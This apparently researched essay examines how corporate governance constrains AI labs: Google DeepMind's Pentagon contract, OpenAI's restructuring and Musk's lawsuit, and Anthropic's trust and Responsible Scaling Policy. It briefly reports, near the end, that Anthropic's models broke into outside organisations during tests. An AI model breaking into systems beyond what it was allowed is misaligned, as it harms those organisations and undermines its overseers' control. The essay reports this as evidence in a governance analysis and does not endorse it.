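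The contract permits "any lawful government purpose", according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. The contract also says that the models are not intended for, and should not be used for, domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Some news reports described this as a ban, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI believes that "should not" expresses a wish, whereas "shall not" would have created an obligation. The contract also says that Google has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and commits Google to adjusting its safety filters at the government's request. OpenAI says it kept full control of its own filters in a similar deal.

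DeepMind's researchers learned of Google's Pentagon deal from the news. In Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, one of them said that senior managers had repeatedly told staff Google would not give in to the Pentagon's demands and had asked staff to trust them. A Google director resigned over the military contracts in June, according to Collins (2026) in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, left for the same reason in October, according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. The BBC spoke to several others who had resigned or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

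Google can reply that an elected government, rather than a company, should decide which lawful uses of AI serve the country's defence. This is a serious argument, particularly for anyone who worries about private power, because a company that could veto military operations would hold a power no voter had given it. Google is not unusual either, since it was one of eight companies in the classified-network agreements the Pentagon announced on 1 May, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). But DeepMind's founders asked for the opposite arrangement when they sold the company, and Google accepted it.

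### What Google gave DeepMind

The founders sold because AI research was expensive. According to 9to5Google, DeepMind could have stayed independent, but Google offered computing power and steady funding. Google then supported the laboratory for years while DeepMind made large losses and published much of its findings. DeepMind had published more than a thousand papers by 2020, including thirteen in *Nature* or *Science*, according to Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind*.

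AlphaFold is the best evidence in favour of this arrangement. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. In 2021 DeepMind published the code of its second version and, with a European research institute, opened a free database of predictions, which grew to more than 200 million structures within a year. The work solved a problem that had been open for fifty years (Hassabis and Manyika 2026, introduction), and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. No contract required Google to give the predictions away, and few universities could have paid for the project.

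AlphaFold is weak evidence of how Google would treat AGI. Predicting the shapes of proteins was never central to Google's business, so it gave up little by sharing the work and gained prestige. Google shared less once it had a commercial interest in the field. When DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024, it withheld the code, and Alphabet's drug company, Isomorphic Labs, was already using the system. DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use six months later, after scientists protested. Google is also more secretive about Gemini, which competes directly with OpenAI's products.

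Hassabis also had reasons to stay after the talks failed. At Google, he could influence one of the few companies able to build AGI while working from London. He told an audience in April 2026 that the people making AI "shouldn't just be from 20 square miles of the U.S.", according to Fortune (2026). If he had left, Google would have continued without him, perhaps with less concern for safety. Outsiders would not see much of this influence, because they cannot tell which bad decisions he prevented.

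The public decisions are less encouraging. Hassabis defended the removal of the weapons pledge publicly, and Google signed the classified contract while he ran the laboratory. In August 2026 he gave up daily management to become Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Hassabis told staff that AGI was close and that he wanted time to influence what was coming. He may have that influence as an adviser, but the public cannot rely on a safeguard that depends on one person's standing with management.

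### Who could enforce the promises

Employees can sometimes restrain a parent company even when no one outside it can enforce its promises. In 2018, Google's employees made it change course on Project Maven. They had no legal power, but Google needed their skills. The same kind of protest failed in 2026, after OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms and the government had punished Anthropic for refusing them. Staff still have some leverage. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late in August, and some people inside the company told Axios that low morale was partly to blame. But employees can use this leverage only if they know what the company is doing, which is difficult with a classified contract.

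After the sale, Google owned DeepMind, the other party to the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. The agreement looked stronger because it was a contract, but Google could choose DeepMind's directors, who would then be unlikely to sue it. The founders might have had their own claim if they had signed personally, but they would have been suing their employer.

The two sides could have avoided this problem by giving an outsider, such as a charity or a university, the right to enforce the contract, which English and American law both allow. The outsider would also have needed a right to information in order to detect breaches. A special share with a veto over certain decisions would have been stronger, because its holder would not have to go to court and prove a loss. The British government holds such shares in the defence companies BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce, mainly to prevent foreign control.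 Google might have refused these terms or offered a lower price, but the founders had another potential buyer in 2014 and could have asked for them.

Who enforces a safeguard matters as much as its legal form. A government could credibly hold a veto over the sale of an AI laboratory or the release of a dangerous system, but it would be poorly suited to enforcing a company's promise to stay out of military work, because its own armed forces would be among the customers asking the company to break that promise.

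## OpenAI's change from nonprofit to company

OpenAI's founders did not want Google to build AGI first. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that nobody could stop the development of AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. They founded OpenAI that December with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. In a 2017 email, Sutskever told Musk that the other co-founders shared Musk's fear of an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, and that they should therefore not create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. Lawsuits later made both emails public. Altman testified in 2026 that the founders thought no single person should control AGI, however good their intentions, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

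### The nonprofit and its Charter

The founders set up OpenAI in Delaware as a corporation without stock, according to papers that OpenAI (2017) filed with California's charity regulator. Musk and other backers pledged $1 billion. OpenAI's beneficiaries were all of humanity, and Delaware's attorney general represents them under state law, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI therefore had an outside enforcer from the start, which DeepMind's agreement with Google lacked. But the attorney general did not open her review of OpenAI's restructuring until October 2024, almost nine years after OpenAI was founded.

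In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It said that its primary duty was to humanity, and that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build safe and beneficial AGI. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

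OpenAI alone decides whether a rival meets these conditions, and it can always conclude that the rival is too careless or that AGI is more than two years away. The promise also depends on a competitor accepting the help. Still, the promise gives employees and critics a public standard to hold OpenAI to. No other large AI developer had made such a specific commitment at the time.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new list of OpenAI's principles published in April 2026, does not repeat the promise. Altman wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve safety problems before going further. A company can do that without giving up its own project. He also wrote that OpenAI would be open about when and why its principles changed, but he did not explain why he left out the promise.

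### The profit cap and Microsoft's money

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Murray and Andhov (2026) explain in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

Suppose an early investor put in $10 million, with returns capped at 100 times the investment, or $1 billion. If the stake earned $300 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it earned $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $4 billion. The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, and its founders expected AGI to make it so. OpenAI said it would set lower multiples for later investors, but it did not publish the full terms.

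OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said the cap on investors' returns would keep the company from chasing unlimited profit and deploying something catastrophically dangerous. But a hundredfold return is a strong reason to take risks, so the cap probably did more to share the profits of AGI than to make anyone careful.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI at first and more than $13 billion over time. Under their 2019 partnership, Microsoft provided cloud computing in exchange for extensive rights over OpenAI's work and restrictions on how OpenAI could raise other capital, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft's rights did not extend to AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built it. The board could then have kept AGI off the market if that was better for humanity.

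This clause gave both companies a financial interest in the definition of AGI, because declaring that AGI had been reached would have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's best technology. The Information reported in 2024 that the two companies had privately agreed to define AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to check than how a machine compares with human workers, but a system could be dangerous long before it earned that much.

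### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, four of the six directors, voted to dismiss him. They had the legal power to do it. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and the investors had no vote.

Microsoft and the employees had more practical power than the board. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go. If they had left, the board would have controlled a company that had hardly any staff and depended on Microsoft for its computing. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale at risk. Altman was back within five days. Toner,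 McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair.

The law professors Murray and Andhov conclude that commercial interests defeated the mechanism meant to hold OpenAI to its mission. The outcome supports them, but the board had also weakened its own position by giving staff almost no explanation for dismissing Altman, a popular chief executive. The new board commissioned a review by the law firm WilmerHale, and OpenAI published only a summary of it in 2024. According to that summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety or finances, and Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Nobody can tell from these events whether the staff would have supported a board that pointed to a specific danger.

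Google employees had used the same kind of leverage in 2018 to force the company out of a military contract. OpenAI's employees used it to overrule the board responsible for the company's mission. A safeguard that depends on employees will therefore favour what they want, including money when the company's shares are rising quickly.

Altman's dismissal and return set off the effort to restructure the company, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the team working on controlling future AI systems, left in May 2024. Leike said publicly that safety had become less important to OpenAI than new products.

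### The October 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity for causes such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The company completed the revised plan on 28 October 2025.

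The table below follows a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The group had campaigned against the original plan, with help from Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the company | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
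| Mission and profit | Mission came first | Directors would balance the two at best | Mission comes first on safety and security only |
| Governance of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not reserved | Not reserved |
| Promise to stop and assist | In the Charter | Not mentioned | Kept with the rest of the Charter |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |

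The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion at the time, in the new company. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, called Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. These shares give it the sole right to appoint directors, and it can remove them at any time. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes matched the holdings of October 2025, investors would need about 90% of the shares outside the foundation to win such a vote, and Microsoft alone could block it. The risk that investors remove a director for putting safety first is therefore small for now,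 but it will grow if new share issues dilute the foundation's stake.

Seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, according to a list OpenAI published. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance, but it means that the directors meant to supervise the company are mostly supervising themselves. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control is "illusory", because nothing shows that the nonprofit ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try to assert itself in 2023, but most of the directors who tried lost their seats.

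Dismissing the chief executive may also have become harder. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an expert witness for Musk testified that dismissal now requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, rather than a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. The 2023 board would have met the new requirement, since all three of its outside directors voted against Altman. Whether the directors could withstand the reaction to a dismissal matters more than the change in the voting rule.

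### The attorneys general's conditions

The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the restructuring if OpenAI met certain conditions. The most important is that the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making decisions about safety and security. This duty is much stronger than that of an ordinary public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain criticizes it for not covering subjects such as lobbying, where profit and the public interest can also conflict.

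The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions or halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the directors' papers. A second foundation director had to leave the company's board within a year.

OpenAI has not published the document that sets out the committee's full powers. The committee will need its own expert staff to challenge the company's engineers. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, but the committee's independence will be clear only when it orders a halt that management opposes.

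In its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI also promised to publish the Charter and to report publicly every year on its progress toward the mission. Its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, and must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to examine the change. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

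The agreement has gaps. The foundation's board may give up its Class N shares and, with them, its control of the company. Twenty-one days might be enough for an attorney general to go to court, but it is very little time to investigate a company of this size. Delaware's attorney general says the company must use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission, while the California agreement only requires it to publish them. Not For Private Gain argues that the promise to stop and assist would bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation. Both attorneys general are elected, so enforcement may depend on who wins the next election.

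OpenAI's first annual report was due about a year after the restructuring. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) listed what the report should cover so that the public could judge whether the company was keeping to its mission.

### What the nonprofit gave up

The foundation lost its right to profits above the caps. In the earlier example, it would have received $4 billion of the early investor's $5 billion. Now the investor keeps everything, and the foundation benefits only through its own shares. It is better off if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company, because a 26% stake is far more than 2%, but probably worse off if AGI brings the enormous profits the founders designed the cap for.

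In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the change a theft from the public, arguing that the nonprofit used to own most of the future profits of a company worth well over $500 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI can check his estimate without knowing the profit caps. The foundation will receive more stock if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which may compensate for part of the loss. But this also gives the foundation, which is responsible for safety, a financial reason to prefer fast growth.

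The foundation also lost its claim to govern AGI. OpenAI had said that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit, and its contract with Microsoft allowed the board to keep AGI from being sold. Under the 2025 agreement, Microsoft's rights run until 2032 and cover models built after AGI. An independent panel of experts must confirm any announcement by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. The panel gives outsiders a role in deciding what counts as AGI, but its purpose is to settle a commercial question between OpenAI and Microsoft.

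Critics also note that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the change with the restructuring, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces the final cut to the 2024 version. The shorter statement is a poor sign of OpenAI's priorities, but the company's legal duties on safety come from its certificate and the attorneys general's conditions, which are stricter than the old wording.

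### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, said the defendants had taken a charity's assets and enriched themselves. His lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk wanted the court to award up to $150 billion to the charitable side, remove Altman from the board and undo the for-profit structure.

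OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk's gifts came without conditions. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, tried to merge it into his car company, Tesla, and stopped donating when they refused. They said he sued only after founding a competitor, xAI. But Brockman had written in his private journal that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out. He told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

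After a three-week trial, the jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. He said that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI said that the three years had begun much earlier, since Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. The nine jurors reached their verdict in less than two hours on 18 May 2026. It was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had assisted the breach.

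OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the finding that Musk sued too late substantive, because it meant that Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Time limits exist partly to prevent that. But under the verdict form, the jurors had to stop once they found a claim late, so neither they nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Murray and Andhov say the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations. Musk was one of the few people with both a plausible right to sue and the money for a long trial, and he also stood to gain if a rival lost. The attorneys general had a better claim to speak for the public, but they had already settled for conditions on the restructuring, and no court has decided whether it was lawful.

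Musk said that he would appeal. Judge Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He also had to wait because other parts of the case were still open, so the day after the verdict he asked for an early final judgment on the dismissed claims, which would have let him appeal at once. As of August 2026, the court had not granted one and he had not appealed, according to a Chinese-language legal commentary, Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. The remaining claims concern competition law, including whether OpenAI and Microsoft used exclusive deals to shut out rivals such as xAI. The judge has expressed doubts about these claims because competition in AI is fierce, and has appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

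### The share listing

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In May, it had been preparing to list by the end of the year. In November, Brockman said he thought the company would be ready in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

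A stock market listing would benefit the public in some ways. OpenAI would have to publish audited accounts and describe its main risks, and investors could sue if it misled them. But it would also have to answer to shareholders who bought at a very high price and expect fast growth. The special duty on safety would still apply, but directors would have to carry it out while seeing every day whether their caution was lowering the share price.

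### Whether a nonprofit could have raised the money

OpenAI defends the change mainly by arguing that AGI costs more than donors will give. Its lawyers told the jury that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). Its early fundraising supports this argument. Its backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI has said that it received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. Microsoft's first investment was about seven times those donations. No charity could have matched the hundreds of billions of dollars that the largest technology companies now spend each year.

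This justifies having a commercial arm, but not everything OpenAI did later. Under the 2019 structure, which capped profits and kept a nonprofit in charge, OpenAI raised more than $13 billion from Microsoft, and investors valued the company at $157 billion in October 2024. Fortune also traces one of the limits on raising capital to OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft. That limit would have existed whatever the nonprofit's role.

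OpenAI has a better case for removing the cap. It said in December 2024 that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares and a less unusual structure. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank reserved the right to cut its planned investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. When the deal closed, Fortune (2025) reported that ordinary shares and a stronger voice for shareholders seemed critical to raising the billions of dollars OpenAI still needed. Some investors might have accepted a higher cap instead, but OpenAI has not shown publicly that it offered them one.

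The argument for ending the nonprofit's control now looks weakest. OpenAI proposed to end that control, kept it because two attorneys general insisted, and still raised money. Investors valued the company at $852 billion by May 2026, and by November it was discussing raising another $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. Either nonprofit control deters investors much less than OpenAI had suggested, or investors do not expect the foundation to use it against them.

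The defence also assumes that OpenAI itself has to build AGI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* answers that the charity's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. OpenAI's Charter supports both sides. In it, OpenAI wrote that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough and that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, but also that it would step aside for a safer project. A company with shareholders can easily commit to staying at the cutting edge, since that serves their interests, but stepping aside would mean abandoning a business that investors have valued at hundreds of billions of dollars.

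## Anthropic's trust and its safety policy

Seven people who left OpenAI in 2020 founded Anthropic the following year. Dario Amodei became its chief executive and his sister Daniela its president. The founders wanted to show that a commercial developer could put safety first, and they set up a trust that could elect directors. They also published a policy on when the company would stop. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

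### The case for careful developers at the front

Anthropic's founders believe that powerful AI is coming whether or not they build it. If they are right, staying out would leave the work to people who worry less about the dangers. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), three lawyers who helped to design the trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders saw few laws restraining AI companies and thought Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* adds that good safety research requires frontier models, and that commercial success makes these easier to pay for. A successful company can also start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its precautions.

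The main objection is that Anthropic adds one more competitor to the race, and each strong model it releases gives the others a reason to hurry. Twice now, people worried about the leading developer have started a new competitor. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google, and Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI over similar worries.

Whether Anthropic does more good than harm depends on how much sooner dangerous AI arrives because of it and how much more careful its rivals become, neither of which anyone can measure. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It has competed much harder since then. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier. In *Anthropic Files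 Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz says the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

There is some evidence of a race to the top. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. But governments were asking for such frameworks at the time, so Anthropic can claim only part of the credit.

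The founders' argument also gives the company no obvious point at which to stop. If a careful developer does good by being at the frontier, it always has a reason to stay there, even when that means being less careful. Someone therefore needs the power to make the company stop.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Even in a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, shareholders normally choose the directors, who then have little reason to put the public first. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to address this problem. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that carries no right to profits but lets the trust elect and remove some of the directors. Its five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company.

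In 2023 the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and later two and then three. A comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the certificate, under which the trust would gain its majority on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising condition was met first. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, by a critic who obtained the document from the state of Delaware, dates the majority to November 2024.

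The trust was slow to use its power. It was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice of Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, until May 2024. By then two of the five original trustees had left, and the trust had not yet replaced them.

Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive, has chaired the trust from the start. The other original trustees were Jason Matheny of RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. Christiano was the only one known mainly for technical research on AI safety, and he left in April 2024. Later appointments include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance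 body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke, for example, knows how a large institution behaves in a crisis but would need others to tell him whether a model was dangerous.

The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need. Morley and colleagues say the company may refuse for certain reasons, such as to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. They also say that the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough, can act to enforce the trust, but they mention no public official with that right. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, answers to two attorneys general.

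### Who votes on what

Anthropic reorganised its shares before the listing. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes five classes, of which the public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Holder | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, adding up to 49.9% of the vote on general matters |
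| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes Class T directors |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a narrow set of issues |

Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Neither can vote for directors or on ordinary shareholder proposals. They have more influence as suppliers, because Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether it uses them or not. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 either, but it helped bring Altman back.

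Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of them can decide every general shareholder vote. This spreads power more widely than at Meta, where Zuckerberg alone has a majority of the votes. But the founders' control doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

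The board now has seven seats, and news reports differ on how many the trust controls. The Tech Portal says the trust elects four directors. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports in more detail that the trust elects three directors outright and nominates a fourth, whose appointment or removal requires the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are expected to control that committee.

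Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations. It exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of most directors, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust has that control. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on its nominating committee. That committee can veto the trust's fourth choice.

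### How shareholders could change the trust

Anthropic calls the trust an experiment and has always allowed shareholders to change it without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. AI Lab Watch found the thresholds in the certificate that applied before the listing. From November 2025, a change to the trust's powers needed either 85% of all votes or the support of 75% of the founders' voting stock, half of the stock from the first funding round and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. Before then, it needed either 75% of all votes or a simple majority of each of those three groups.

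At least 75% of the directors also had to agree. On a board of five that meant four, so at least two of the three directors elected by the trust would have had to vote to weaken it. This was a strong protection, but AI Lab Watch still worried about the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, AI Lab Watch argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

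The prospectus answered some of these questions. Mowshowitz concludes from it that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. Employees get Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most votes have given up the most money. That makes them less likely to overrule the trust for personal gain, though they may have other reasons to side with the founders.

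The founders' special share lasts until their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days in a row. After a 450-day transition, Class F and Class E disappear and the trust has the most power on the board. The trust is therefore weakest while the founders are still there, and AGI may arrive during that time.

### A dispute over releasing a model

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that would earn billions of dollars, but tests suggest it could help people make biological weapons. The trustees want to hold it back for six months. Investors want it released at once because a competitor is about to release something similar.

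The trustees cannot order a delay or dismiss the chief executive, the second of which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They can only work through the directors they elect. If the founders side with the trustees, the investors cannot outvote them. Even voting together, public investors have 49.9% of the vote and cannot elect a single director. They can sell their shares, or sue, arguing that the board gave too little weight to their returns. But the law allows the board to put safety first, and courts rarely overturn an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it.

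If the founders side with the investors, the result is much less certain. The trust's three directors would probably vote for the delay and the three whom the founders can elect would vote against it, so the seventh director would decide. If that director supports the trust, the board can delay the model and, if management refuses, replace the chief executive. The founders could still ask employees to help them overrule the trust. If the seventh director supports the founders, Anthropic releases the model. The trust could replace its own three directors, but that would not change the result, and it could not remove the seventh without the committee's consent.

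The trust can therefore protect Anthropic from outside investors, but it might not win a dispute with the founders. According to Head Topics, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, has similarly said that the trust has a limited ability to hold the company to account on safety. Public investors who buy Class A shares, like everyone else, are relying mostly on the judgment of seven people.

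### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The trust affects who makes decisions at Anthropic. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, sets out what it should do when a model becomes dangerous. The policy was the first safety framework from a large AI developer. A safety framework is a set of rules a company publishes for itself on which dangers require which precautions.

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model at the third level would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe, for example by helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic would test its models regularly during training. If a model approached the next level, the company would need stronger protection against theft and misuse before continuing. Anthropic promised in the 2023 text to "pause the scaling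 and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its progress outpaced its ability to follow these procedures.

The safety policy partly answered the objection that Anthropic was just another company racing to build AGI. A developer that will stop on its own when it can't make its models safe adds less pressure to race than one that will continue regardless. Under the policy, Anthropic applied the third level's safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The safeguards were ready, so it did not have to pause.

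But Anthropic wrote the rules, ran most of the tests and judged the results. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust, without needing its consent. Nobody outside the company could enforce the promise to pause.

### The revision of February 2026

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, Anthropic would still delay a dangerous model if it believed it had a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company no longer promised to stop without such a lead. The new version relies more on disclosure. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with its goals for future precautions, and Risk Reports that assess the dangers of its models.

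Anthropic used the policy's introduction to defend the change, writing that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, told TIME magazine that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models. In 2023 the company had hoped that rivals would make similar promises and that governments would turn them into law. By 2026 the American government had become more hostile to regulation. A single company may also be unable to take some of the strongest precautions, such as protecting model weights from theft by a foreign state.

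The argument for the revision is the founders' original argument applied to the pause. If the world is safer with Anthropic at the front, it is more dangerous when Anthropic stops and others don't. Anyone who accepted the original argument in 2021 has some reason to accept the revision.

Critics reply that Anthropic dropped the promise just as it was becoming expensive to keep. Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told TIME the revision was more evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

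The condition about a lead makes the new promise much weaker. The promise doesn't apply in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, and a company with a big lead loses little by pausing. Anthropic also decides for itself how big its lead is. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic clearly had the best model available in late October 2026, but only until OpenAI's next releases. Such a lead might last only weeks, and Anthropic could easily say it wasn't significant.

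Anthropic can still choose to pause. It suspended some riskier training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, after its models broke into outside organisations during tests. But customers, rivals and governments can no longer cite a rule that requires it to pause.

### The share listing

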